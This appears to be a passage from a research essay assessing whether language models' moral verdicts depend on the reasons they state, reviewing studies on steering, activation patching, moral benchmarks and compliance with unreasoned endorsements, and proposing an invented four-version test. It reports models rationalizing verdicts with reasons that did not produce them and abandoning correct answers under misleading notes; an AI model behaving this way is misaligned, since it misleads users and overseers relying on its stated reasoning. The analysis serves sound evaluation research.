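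*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* provides some evidence that the written reasoning does not always produce the answer. When steering changed an answer, the models' reasoning sometimes included a false premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow from them, so the text can't easily explain the new answer. But the researchers added the steering direction at every step, including when the model wrote its answer, so they may have changed the answer directly. They suggest testing this by stopping the steering before the final answer. Another check would be to give the reasoning with the false premise to the same model without steering. If the model still called the tool, the reasoning would be enough to produce the action.

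Unlike probing, steering changes a possible cause, so it can show that the cause makes a difference. However, that cause is a direction in the activations, which need not correspond to any reason the model would cite. Steering also creates a situation that would not arise in normal use. Like the choice-blindness experiment, it can show that a decision forced on the subject can be rationalized, but not how often the subject rationalizes its own decisions.

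Even if researchers can read and change a model's decision before any reasoning appears, that decision may be only a leaning, which the model would revise if it found a good objection while writing out its reasoning. Or the model may have reasoned silently while processing the question, in which case the verdict can rest on the right facts even if the chain of thought comes too late to affect it. To distinguish these possibilities from a verdict that ignores the reasons altogether, researchers have to vary the facts in the question as well as the text of the chain of thought or the activations.

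### Looking inside a model on moral questions

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, trained probes to identify which ethical theory a model uses in a reasoning step, not to predict its verdict. They had models answer questions from three moral benchmarks in four written steps. Another model rated each step by dividing 100 points among five theories, such as Kant's ethics of duty and utilitarianism. The theory with the most points changed in more than half of the transitions between steps. For the two models they probed, the probes' predictions were 17% to 22% closer to the ratings than guesses based only on the step number.

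Huang and colleagues also report a "faithfulness" score of about 0.19 for all three models in their main analysis. The score reflects whether a judging model considered the changes of theory justified, and how confident it was, so a low score is not evidence that the models did not use their reasoning. A model that kept to one theory throughout could get a perfect score even if its written steps had no effect on its verdict. The human annotators were also much more generous than the low score implies, and considered the changes justified in 94.4% of 90 judgments.

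In another of their experiments, six models answered the same 100 moral questions with and without instructions to reason in structured steps. When the models were free to use any theories, the structure raised the proportion of answers that matched the benchmarks from 53.8% to 60.8%. It made no such difference when the instructions confined them to a single theory. This suggests that what the models wrote had some effect on their verdicts, although the instructions could have affected the verdicts in other ways.

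Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied how 14 models reach moral verdicts without a chain of thought. They gave the models pairs of phrases to complete, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and the same phrase with "Mocking" in place of "Comforting". They then ran a model on the worse phrase, but replaced the output of one attention head, a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones, with its output from the better phrase. If this moves the model's answer toward "good" or "acceptable", that head helps produce the verdict.

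In each model, the researchers selected the ten heads that most clearly distinguished moral phrases from neutral ones, then tested them on 227 new pairs of phrases. Some pairs differed morally, some in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, and others only in how good a thing or situation was. Five people had rated the pairs without knowing what the researchers intended. Using new pairs matters because testing components on the examples used to select them makes them look more specialised than they are.

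The ten heads were not specific to moral judgments. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on pairs about other norms when the phrase ended in "morally" and 0.90 times when it didn't. The models used the same heads to judge mocking a child and avoiding one's host at a party. Removing the heads' output still reduced the models' preference for the better version by a fifth to a quarter. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral questions by other researchers, removing the heads eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between the models' judgments of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Removing ten random heads eliminated 1% to 3%.

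The models could still tell moral matters from other ones. When the researchers asked what a pair was "a matter of", each model gave the highest probability to the standard chosen by the human raters 81% to 92% of the time. But this information influenced the verdicts only slightly. In seven of the eight models, removing it or replacing it with the direction for another standard weakened the preference for the better version of moral pairs by 2% to 11%.

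These results make it more plausible that a model can respond to the facts of a case without writing anything. The verdict depended counterfactually on a morally relevant fact, since it changed when "Comforting" became "Mocking", and the heads read the words that had changed. The verdict is no less moral because judgments of manners use the same heads, since people may also use one general capacity to evaluate conduct. However, if these heads are the model's mechanism in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, we can't assume that the mechanism treats moral reasons differently from other reasons.

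Liga and colleagues also found that components can seem to track moral content when they only respond to a word. In one small model, they had identified 91 features (directions in the activations) that seemed to distinguish moral phrases from neutral ones. The features' average response to moral phrases fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when "typically" replaced "morally" at the end, and their response to neutral phrases rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when those phrases ended in "morally". Anyone who trains a probe to read moral verdicts should therefore check that it still works when the question is reworded. The researchers used short phrases, no written reasoning, and models of at most 14 billion parameters, so it remains unclear whether the same heads would have as much effect after a model had written several paragraphs about the case.

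## Testing a language model: does the verdict follow the moral reasons in the case?

The nurse can describe her patient to a language model, get a verdict, then change one fact and ask again in a new conversation. The verdict should probably change if the patient has withdrawn his request for privacy, but it should stay the same if he has only moved to another bed. This tests whether the model recognises moral reasons (receptivity) and whether its verdict changes with them (reactivity).

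### The facsimile problem

Most tests of models' moral abilities check only whether their answers are acceptable. In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) call giving acceptable answers moral performance, and distinguish it from moral competence, the ability to give acceptable answers based on morally relevant considerations. A model might perform well by imitating moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the facsimile problem. Competence is a capacity, like responsiveness to reasons, so a competent model could still rationalize a particular answer.

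Imitation is a serious possibility because experts have published many moral test questions with discussions of the answers, and models have probably read them in training. Haas and colleagues therefore want questions that a model can't have seen before and will probably get wrong if it is merely imitating. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes one of their examples, in which a man donates sperm to help his son have a child. The son would then be both the child's father and its half-brother. This sounds like incest, but no relatives have sex and the mother is not related to the donor. In the story of Julie and Mark, by contrast, psychologists described actual incest but removed the harm.

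One answer to this question would not reveal much, because a model's objection to the donation may come from confusing it with incest or from concern about how the child will understand its family. We could learn more by changing the donor. If the donor were the mother's own father, the verdict should change, since the child's parents would be close relatives. If he were a stranger, any objection based on confused family roles should disappear. A model that has learned only to condemn reproduction involving several members of a family would probably miss these differences. The original example is also less useful now that it has been published, because later models may have been trained on text about it.

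Haas and colleagues propose making such changes systematically. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, each question would have details that researchers could swap, some morally relevant and others not. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. The researchers would also vary the wording and format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to reply briefly in their own words or choose from a list.

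Deciding which details are relevant is itself a moral judgment. A change of bed is an easy case. A harder one is if the nurse adds that she works in a country where families expect to hear a diagnosis before the patient does. A model that changes its verdict might be responding to a relevant custom or giving up a patient's right too easily. Haas and colleagues call the variation in moral norms between cultures and domains the problem of pluralism, and suggest that we may need separate tests for different cultures. Fischer and Ravizza had a similar difficulty, and left it to an imagined interviewer to decide whether someone's pattern of answers made sense.

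Some writers would not call a model morally competent even if it passed all these tests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a strong reading of moral competence that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. On that reading, current models are not morally competent. The weaker reading is enough here, because a verdict can depend on the patient's request whether or not the model cares about him.

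### Does the model notice the relevant facts?

The experts who wrote arguments for *MOREBENCH* also wrote a rubric of 10 to 30 weighted criteria for each of its 1,000 dilemmas. The criteria cover whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly, helps with the dilemma and avoids harmful advice. Another model decides which criteria each answer meets. On the 500 public dilemmas, 13 models scored between 63 and 75 out of 100, with a mean of 70.9.

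*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that these scores make the models look worse than they are, because a good answer need not mention every relevant consideration. The colleague who tells the nurse, "No, because the patient asked us to keep it private", would score badly even if she had thought of everything on the list. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the philosophers' own task of writing a rubric, and had the judge decide how much of the human rubric each model's rubric captured. On 100 dilemmas, the rubrics of three large models captured 84% to 89% of the human content, while their ordinary answers scored 68 to 72. The difference was larger for four small models, whose rubrics captured 81% to 86% while their ordinary answers scored 54 to 58.

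They also found that many of the human criteria were too demanding. Under the benchmark's instructions, each criterion should require only what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria against this instruction and proposed new wording for those that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposals. Together they changed 44% of the criteria. The mean score then rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained between 17 and 21 points.

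Making a criterion easier to meet will raise scores, so the gain alone doesn't show that the old scores were wrong. It matters more whether good answers still score higher than weak ones under the new criteria. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 after the rewriting, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro at 88.9. Zhu and Lazar suggest that even small models pick up most of the relevant moral knowledge in pretraining. Or the criteria may have become so general that any thorough answer meets them. The rubric-writing results are open to the same doubt, because a long list of general points, such as considering everyone affected, would match part of almost any human rubric. One way to check would be to have the judge compare each human rubric with a model's rubric for a different dilemma.

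Zhu and Lazar report that the models' rubrics also included considerations the philosophers had left out. They compared rubrics for 100 dilemmas, chosen because the human rubrics seemed to contain the most unique points. The rubrics from 11 models contained 5,748 points missing from the human ones, while the human rubrics contained 2,542 points missing from the models'. But 2,559 of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some people would not count these as moral considerations. Without this category on either side, the ratio falls from 2.26 to about 1.6. The philosophers more often noticed particular consequences that the models' rubrics left out, including effects on careers, institutions and relationships.

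These dilemmas also make the relevant facts easy to find. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical abilities of language models and found that the vast majority used scenarios that already highlight what matters morally. In a nurse's long handover notes, by contrast, the patient's request might be a single line between his blood pressure and a complaint about lunch.

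Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared how models handle the two kinds of scenario. In their first experiment, six models and a group of lay people responded to 12 published scenarios by identifying the relevant features, weighing them, explaining why they mattered, reaching a conclusion and listing any further information they would want. About 590 other people then compared the responses in pairs. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new scenarios that avoided morally loaded words and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details.

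They summarised the comparisons with a number β for each model. The probability that an assessor would prefer the model's response to the lay person's is

1 / (1 + e^(−β))

so a β of 0 means the two are equally likely to win. On identifying the relevant features of the published scenarios, four of the six models did significantly better than the lay people, and GPT-4o did best with a β of 0.33, or a 58% chance of winning. On the new scenarios, none of the six did better and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of winning fell from 53% to 41%. Gemini 1.5 Flash had a 45% chance and DeepSeek's model 47%.

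The drop suggests that some of the models' earlier success depended on scenarios that already supplied part of the analysis, or that the models had seen in training. But the differences are modest, and the researchers picked the best of several lay responses to each scenario for the comparison. The lay people in the second experiment may also have written better responses than those in the first. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people on any of the five questions, which raises doubts about how well the assessors could recognise good moral analysis. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may be much better at finding a fact in a long text.

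All these results, like the *MOREBENCH* scores for chains of thought, measure the quality of a text, so a good result cannot show that the verdict rests on the reasons listed. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their results don't settle whether models make their judgments for the right reasons.

A bad score can be more informative. If the model missed the patient's request in the handover notes, its "no" can't rest on that request. The nurse would still have to check that the model had missed the request and not just left it out of a short answer. She could do this by asking it directly what the patient wanted.

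### Stated principles and chosen actions

A model that recognises a reason may still not act on it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* looked for this in more than 600 responses from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma, in which a man could save his wife by stealing a drug he can't afford. Another model assigned each response to one of Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, and placed 86% in the top two, the post-conventional stages. The paper says that about 20% of human adults reason at those stages, and about half at stage 4, where people appeal to rules and social order.

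The models' stages of moral reasoning hardly changed with the dilemma or the prompt. The researchers conclude that the models are not responding to the problems, because a system that gives the same output for different inputs is not reasoning about them. They call the pattern "moral ventriloquism" and suggest that the models learned this way of talking in alignment training.

This inference is weak because a stage describes the kind of justification someone gives, not the verdict. A colleague who always argued from patients' right to decide who knows about their illness would be at the same stage in every case, yet she would say no for one patient and yes for another. The models' choices did vary between dilemmas. Nearly all the models broke the rule in the trolley problem and in the dilemmas about stolen food and a broken promise, and nearly all followed it in the dilemma about a doctor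 telling the truth. Their choices were more mixed in the Heinz and lifeboat dilemmas. The researchers comment that the choice of action depends on the dilemma, not the model.

The variation does not prove reasoning either, because all six dilemmas are famous and a model could have learned the usual answer to each. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to change details within a dilemma, for example by replacing Heinz's wife with a stranger or making the drug unlikely to work.

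The high consistency scores also don't show that each model gave the same response to every dilemma. The scores are intraclass correlations above 0.90, where the maximum is 1, and the appendix explains that the researchers treated the models as subjects and the dilemmas as raters. High values therefore mean that models with higher stages on one dilemma also had higher stages on the others. Differing from most human adults doesn't show that a model isn't reasoning, since a moral philosopher would probably score as high. The researchers acknowledge that their interpretation could be circular, because Kohlberg's top stages resemble what developers reward in training.

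The researchers consider moral decoupling their most direct evidence. Some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave high-stage justifications for actions that the researchers associate with lower stages. If a model really argues for one action and chooses another, it recognises a reason without acting on it, and the reason it cites is not the basis of its choice. Across all the models, though, justifications and choices were strongly associated (Cramér's V = 0.61, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one).

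It is hard to decide which stage an action belongs to. In one analysis, the researchers count breaking the rule as the principled action. By this standard, the colleague who says no out of respect for the patient's request would count as decoupled, because she gives a principled reason for doing what the hospital rule also requires. Yet her reason supports her verdict. Some of the reported mismatches may be of this kind, especially in the doctor's dilemma, where the models nearly always followed the rule.

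A better test would compare each argument's conclusion with the action chosen. For future work, the researchers suggest a similar test using pairs of dilemmas in which the more impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the correct action. They also accept that behavior alone can't establish that the models lack moral reasoning.

### Changes that should make no difference

If the nurse mentions that she has just come from a funeral, the model's verdict about the daughter should stay the same. According to Zhu and Lazar, Shaw and colleagues (2026) found that incidental emotional context like this can shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. The lack of ambiguity matters because a trivial detail might change anyone's verdict in a close dilemma, but it shouldn't when the answer is fairly clear.

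*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) summarises two other studies that changed how a question was put. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models show a stronger omission bias than people do, meaning a preference for harm from doing nothing over harm from acting. They also found that the models' decisions could flip depending on how a yes-or-no question was framed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) made many kinds of changes to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and found the models' verdicts systematically unstable.

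To interpret such results, we need to know how often a model's answer changes when the question stays the same. Suppose a model's answers are somewhat random, and it says no to the nurse 80% of the time. If she asks the same question twice, the two answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If a researcher added a funeral to the second version and 32% of the pairs of answers differed, she would have found no effect of the funeral. Researchers can account for this randomness by comparing the rate of "no" over many runs of each version, or by subtracting the rate at which answers to identical questions differ.

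A verdict can respond to an irrelevant detail and still rest mainly on the cited reason, so we need to compare that detail's effect with the effect of a relevant change. If withdrawing the request lowers the rate of "no" from 95% to 10%, while mentioning the funeral lowers it only to 90%, the verdict depends much more on the patient's wishes than on the nurse's mood. If both changes have the same effect, we have little reason to believe the model's explanation.

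Some details that look irrelevant can matter morally. The daughter's tears could be a distraction, but they could also suggest that she already fears the worst and that silence is hurting her.

### Pushback without an argument

When a user disagrees with a model, a model that reasons well should change its answer if the user is right and keep it if the user is wrong. Kim and Flanigan tested whether models do this, using 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones. The moral questions came from ETHICS, the benchmark that Liga and colleagues also used. Each question had two options, A and B, one of them labeled correct.

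The researchers then added a note to each question endorsing one of the options without giving any reason for it. Some notes appealed to experts, and the strongest of these claimed that leading authorities considered the option the only correct answer. Others appealed to a majority of respondents. Helpful notes endorsed the labelled answer and misleading notes endorsed the other one. Combining two kinds of note, three strengths, two directions and three prompt styles produced 36 versions of each question, and nine models gave 972,000 responses.

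The beneficial compliance rate is how often a model that was initially wrong switched to the labelled answer after a helpful note. The harmful compliance rate is how often a model that was initially right gave up its answer after a misleading one. Kim and Flanigan define compliance asymmetry as

A = beneficial compliance rate / harmful compliance rate

An A well above 1 means the model follows good advice more readily than bad advice, and an A of 1 means it makes no distinction. The table gives averages for the nine models with the strongest notes, when they answered without written reasoning.

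| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right before any note | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Wrong answers corrected after a helpful note | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Right answers given up after a misleading note | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Compliance asymmetry | 1.58 | 1.04 |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models are "direction-blind" on moral questions. They suggest that models can check a note about a fact against what they know, but on moral questions they have learned from varied human judgments and have nothing similar to check a note against.

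The ratio of 1.58 for factual questions is the average of nine models' ratios, and a few models raise it considerably. Dividing the average rates in the table gives only 1.26. GPT-4o had a ratio of 3.26, but three of the nine models had ratios below 1, so they followed misleading notes at least as readily as helpful ones.

### Whether the moral result follows from the labels

The 50.3% is the more serious problem. Each moral question had two options, and the researchers balanced the labels between them, so a model could expect to get half right by guessing. None of the nine models scored above 53.4%, and GPT-4o got only 48.6% of the moral questions right, compared with 84.7% of the factual ones.

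If the models' answers are unrelated to the labels, an asymmetry of about 1 is what we should expect however good their moral judgment is. Whether a note counts as helpful or misleading, it contradicts the model's first answer in every case that enters the two rates. Let *f* be the probability that the model gives up its first answer to a particular question when a note contradicts it. Then

beneficial rate = average of *f* over the questions the model got wrong

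harmful rate = average of *f* over the questions the model got right

If someone had assigned the labels by tossing a coin, the questions the model got wrong would be a random half of the total, so the two averages would be about the same and A would be close to 1. Even a model that was excellent at telling good moral advice from bad would get this result, because the labels would be unrelated to which advice was good.

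The factual results mostly fit this explanation. Across the nine models, factual asymmetry rose with accuracy (rank correlation 0.82). Llama-3.2-1B got only 53.0% of the factual questions right and had an asymmetry of 1.05, while Llama-3.2-3B got 57.8% right and had an asymmetry of 0.97. The two Qwen models are exceptions, with accuracies above 70% but asymmetries below 1. So a model that does badly on a set of questions may well look direction-blind on them, even when the questions are about facts.

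Kim and Flanigan report two checks that bear on this worry but don't settle it. The first looks only at answers to which a model had given a probability above 0.9. After misleading notes, models gave up 41.2% of these confident answers on moral questions, compared with 19.3% on factual questions. This suggests that the moral answers were not just hesitant guesses. But Kim and Flanigan report only the harmful rate for confident answers, so we can't calculate an asymmetry, and a model can be confident in answers that have nothing to do with the labels. The check also covers only seven of the nine models, and they call it exploratory.

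In the other check, the researchers kept only questions on which at least seven of the nine models had initially given the same answer. The moral asymmetry was 0.94 on these questions and the factual asymmetry was 1.77. But agreement among the models doesn't show that their answers match the labels. The researchers counted 12,390 cases in which the first answer to a moral question matched the label and 11,892 in which it didn't, so even where the models agreed with one another, they matched the label only 51% of the time.

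This check makes the labels look more doubtful. The counts imply that about 1,350 of the 2,000 moral questions met the standard of agreement. If the models had guessed independently, at least seven of the nine would have agreed on only about 18% of the questions, or 360. Something the models share, other than what the labels record, must therefore have guided their answers. They may all prefer the first option, which would produce agreement without accuracy because the researchers put the labelled answer first exactly half the time. Or something may have gone wrong when the researchers turned the original questions into a choice between A and B.

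A fault of this kind seems more likely than a complete lack of moral knowledge. The models that Liga and colleagues tested distinguished acceptable from unacceptable conduct in scenarios from the same benchmark. One of Kim and Flanigan's examples of flawed reasoning is also puzzling. A model abandons its supposedly correct answer and decides that staying up late to help one's boss is morally acceptable. The full question may contain details that make the new answer wrong, but on its face it is the better one.

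So the comparison of 1.58 with 1.04 does not show that models are worse at telling good pushback from bad on moral questions than on factual ones. To find out, researchers would need moral questions that the models usually answer in line with the labels, such as whether it is acceptable to mock a crying child, and enough wrong answers to calculate a beneficial rate.

### What the notes do show about moral verdicts

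On average, the nine models gave up about 37% of their first answers to moral questions when a strongly worded note contradicted them, whichever answer the label favored. Llama-3.1-70B gave up 10% to 12% of its answers and GPT-4o 13% to 15%, while GPT-4o-mini gave up more than 60%. None of the nine is among the strongest models now available.

Unlike a change of bed, an endorsement can bear on the verdict. If the nurse tells a colleague that every specialist in medical ethics at the hospital thinks the daughter should know, the colleague has some reason to reconsider, even without hearing the specialists' arguments. Deferring to a credible expert can therefore be a way of responding to reasons. The notes in the experiment were less credible, because they were anonymous and the strongest were absurdly emphatic. But a model has few ways to check who wrote a note, and it may have learned that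 text in its prompt usually deserves some trust.

As in the experiments with hints, a model that changes its verdict because of a note should say so. If it cites only the patient's interests, and those interests neither produced the new verdict nor sustain it, the model is rationalizing.

Asking for written reasoning made the models follow the notes more often on average. On moral questions, when they wrote one or two sentences before answering, they gave up 50.7% of their correct answers after misleading notes, up from 37.1%, and corrected 51.0% of their wrong answers after helpful notes, up from 36.8%. GPT-4o gave up 56.0% of its answers under notes citing experts when it could reason at length, compared with about 10% when it answered directly. Telling the models to evaluate the question independently lowered both rates on moral questions to about 17%.

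Kim and Flanigan had GPT-4o-mini sort 500 pieces of reasoning from cases in which a model had followed a misleading note. On moral questions, it classified 81.6% as flawed reasoning that had adopted the note's conclusion or its appeal to authority or popularity. In another 16.0%, the reasoning supported the model's first answer, but the model then gave the note's answer. This second group shows decoupling more clearly than the mismatches between Kohlberg's stages and rule-breaking do, because the final answer contradicts the written argument and so can't be its conclusion.

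The flawed reasoning is harder to interpret, for the same reason as the false premises that models wrote under steering. The note may have changed the answer directly, or by leading the model to accept a bad premise. In the example about the boss, the model's reason is that staying late is commonly accepted, which seems to echo a note about what most respondents think. Some of the reasoning counted as flawed may also just disagree with a doubtful label.

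### Pushback with good and bad arguments

Endorsements don't contain reasons, so they can't test whether a model can tell a good reason from a bad one. Suppose the nurse objects to the model's "no" in two separate conversations. In one, she says the patient withdrew his request this morning. In the other, she says his request doesn't count because he made it at night. Both objections favor telling the daughter, but only the first is a good reason to do so. A model that responds to the difference will change its verdict in the first conversation and keep it in the second.

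This design avoids the difficulty with the labels because nobody has to decide the correct verdict on a disputed question. People can often agree that one argument is better than another even when they disagree about the conclusion. The researcher still has to find arguments that differ only in quality. Good arguments tend to be longer and better written than bad ones, so a model's verdict might depend on the quality of the writing rather than the reasoning. To prevent this, the researcher could write a strong and a weak argument for each verdict, all at the same length and in the same confident style.

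*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a related proposal by Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) to judge moral competence by whether a justification survives critical scrutiny. This can show whether a model can defend its reasons, but it is weaker evidence about whether the verdict rests on them, because a skilful rationalizer can also answer objections. It is more revealing if the model keeps its verdict after admitting that its reason has failed. Even then, as in the interviews about Julie and Mark, the model may have other reasons or may still doubt what the nurse has told it.

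## Combining the tests: one verdict assessed with numbers

Suppose the nurse asks two language models her question, and both reply, "No, because the patient asked us to keep it private." The models and their figures are invented to show what each test adds.

The hospital rule also forbids telling the daughter, so a researcher writes four versions of the case: one with both the request and the rule, one with only the request, one with only the rule, and one with neither. She runs each version 100 times, each time in a new conversation, and counts how often the model's verdict is not to tell her.

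| Version of the case | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request and rule | 97 | 97 |
| Request only | 95 | 15 |
| Rule only | 93 | 96 |
| Neither | 11 | 12 |

The version without the rule should say that the hospital leaves the decision to its staff, and the version without the request should say that the patient has expressed no wish either way. Deleting the sentence about the rule isn't enough, because a model trained on text about many hospitals may still answer as if this one had such a rule.

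### Removing only the request

The simple counterfactual test compares the version with both reasons to the version with only the rule. Without the request, model 1 falls from 97 to 93 and model 2 from 97 to 96. To see whether drops of 4 points and 1 point could be due to chance, we can use a formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for comparing two models' scores. If a model says no in a proportion *p* of *n* runs, the standard error of that proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n). The 95% confidence interval for the difference between two proportions A and B is

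(A − B) ± 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

For model 1, the standard errors are √(0.97 × 0.03/100) = 0.017 and √(0.93 × 0.07/100) = 0.026. Together they give a margin of 6 points, so the interval runs from −2 to 10. For model 2, the margin is 5.1 points and the interval runs from about −4 to 6. Both intervals include zero. The formula is rough for rates this close to 100%, but a more careful method gives similar intervals (−2.5 to 11 for model 1 and −5 to 7 for model 2). The two drops differ by only 3 points, with a margin of nearly 8, so the simple test can't show that the models differ.

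More runs would not help much. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that calculates how large a test must be to detect a given difference 80% of the time. By the same kind of calculation, the researcher would need about 460 runs of each version to detect a real drop from 97% to 93%. She would then know that the request makes a small difference when the rule is also there, but not what the request does without the rule.

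### What the other two versions add

Without the rule, the request raises model 1's rate of "do not tell" from 11 to 95 out of 100, a difference of 84 points with a margin of 7.5. It raises model 2's rate from 12 to 15, a difference of 3 points with a margin of 9.5. So the request is enough on its own to produce the verdict in model 1, but it has almost no effect in model 2, with or without the rule. Model 2 is rationalizing, because its verdict does not depend on the request it cites as a reason. Given the margin, the request could sway a few of model 2's answers, but it could not explain 97 out of 100.

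The rule is enough on its own in both models, raising the rate from 11 to 93 in model 1 and from 12 to 96 in model 2. Once either reason has brought the rate above 90, the other can add almost nothing, which explains why the simple test missed the request's effect in model 1. If the two effects added up, model 1's rate of saying no would be 11 + 84 + 82 = 177 out of 100.

The difference between the models matters most on a ward where no rule covers the case. Model 1 would nearly always keep the patient's secret there, while model 2 would advise telling the daughter 85 times out of 100 despite his request.

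The version with neither reason is a check on the other three. Both models still answer no in about a tenth of its runs, so something else must be leading them to that answer. The figure might be much higher with a real model, since confidentiality is the default in medicine and the model may respect it without a request or a rule. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) points out that repeatedly removing the known causes will eventually reveal a cause hidden behind them. If the figure in the last row had been 90, the researcher would have had to find a third reason and vary that too, which would make eight versions instead of four.

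### What the four versions leave open

In model 1, we still don't know whether the request contributed to the verdict when the rule was also present. Both may have contributed, or the request may have been only a backup for the rule, as the rule was for the colleague who would have remembered it if nobody had asked for privacy. The four figures would be the same either way. In terms of McCain's definition of basing, the request-only version shows that the request can sustain the verdict without the rule, but none of the four versions shows that it was an actual cause when both were present.

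To find out, the researcher has to look inside the model while it processes the version with both reasons. The usual tool is activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, as Liga and colleagues did with their pairs of phrases. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why the direction of copying matters. If two causes are each enough, removing one has no effect, but restoring one to a run that has neither brings the answer back. So she can copy activations from the request-only version into the version with neither reason and see which bring back the "no". This identifies the components that carry the request to the verdict, but it does not yet settle the question, because it only confirms that the request is enough on its own.

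She then needs to measure how strongly those components push toward "no" when the rule is also present. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made this kind of measurement on a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They calculated how much each layer directly raised the score of the model's preferred next word. Then they replaced one layer's output with its output from other prompts and repeated the calculation. In one example, when they disabled the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 contributed much more than before.

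If the request's components in model 1 push toward "no" about as strongly with the rule as without it, the request contributed to the verdict. If they contribute almost nothing until the researcher suppresses the signal from the rule, the request was a backup. The request and the rule may also feed into the same component, such as one that represents the diagnosis as confidential. She would then need path patching, which changes only what one component receives from another, to trace the two routes separately.

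*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this kind of compensation in many later layers of different models, but described it as imperfect and noisy. According to a figure Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup makes up for about 70% of a lost effect.

A more recent paper casts doubt on the idea that backup components lie idle until something needs them. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models judging whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of just deleting this signal, they weakened it in steps and measured how much each later component supported the verdict. The results fitted a straight line:

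E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is the component's support for the verdict, and λ is the strength of the signal. λ is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the signal favors neither answer, and −1 when the researchers have swapped in the signal from a statement with the opposite answer. The constant "own" is the component's support when λ is 0, and the slope γ is how much its support changes as λ increases by 1. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, so their support grew as the signal weakened, and some of them worked against the verdict in the normal run. They were already responding to the signal before it was deleted, and deleting it only removed its negative effect on their support.

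For model 1, the researcher should therefore look at the request's contribution when the rule's signal is at full strength, not at how much it grows when she removes the rule. If the contribution is clearly positive, the request helped to produce the verdict. If it is zero or negative, the request was at most a backup. Researchers may not be able to isolate the signals for a request and a rule this neatly, since a moral case probably involves more than one or two neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking such results on new prompts and patching unrelated activations as a control.

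### An irrelevant detail, an opposing chain of thought and two objections

The four versions test whether the verdict depends on two particular facts. The next table adds more invented figures for how often each model's verdict is not to tell in 100 runs.

| Change | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has moved to another bed | 97 → 96 | 97 → 95 |
| An ellipsis replaces the chain of thought | 97 → 95 | 97 → 96 |
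| An argument for telling replaces the chain of thought | 97 → 40 | 97 → 43 |
| The nurse makes a bad objection | 95 → 90 | 96 → 91 |
| The nurse makes a good objection | 95 → 13 | 96 → 14 |

The change of bed is included for comparison and hardly affects either model. Real models do react to some changes of this kind. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) altered 2,939 dilemmas from Reddit and put them to four models. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. This is hardly more than chance, since repeated runs on unaltered dilemmas disagreed 4% to 13% of the time. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts.

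To add a detail such as the nurse's visit to a funeral, the researcher could follow *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), which puts the distracting event before the scenario and separates the two with the word "Later". She should decide in advance which details to try. If she tries ten and tests each at the 95% level, she has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

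As in the experiments in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, replacing a model's reasoning with an ellipsis can give very different results from replacing it with an opposing argument. Here, both imaginary models can reach their verdicts without their written reasoning, but both often change them when given the opposing argument. If the researcher had tried only the opposing argument, she might have concluded that both models base their verdicts on the reasons they write, even though model 2's written reason has almost no effect on its verdict.

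An objection to one reason won't change the verdict if the other reason is enough to sustain it, so she tests objections to the request on model 1 in the request-only version, and objections to the rule on model 2 in the rule-only version. The nurse tells model 1 either that the request doesn't count because the patient made it at night, or that he withdrew it this morning, and she tells model 2 either that the rule doesn't count because it hangs in a corridor, or that the hospital has just repealed it. Both models mostly keep their verdict after the bad objection and change it after the good one. Model 2 is therefore responsive to reasons, even though it cites a different reason from the one it responds to.

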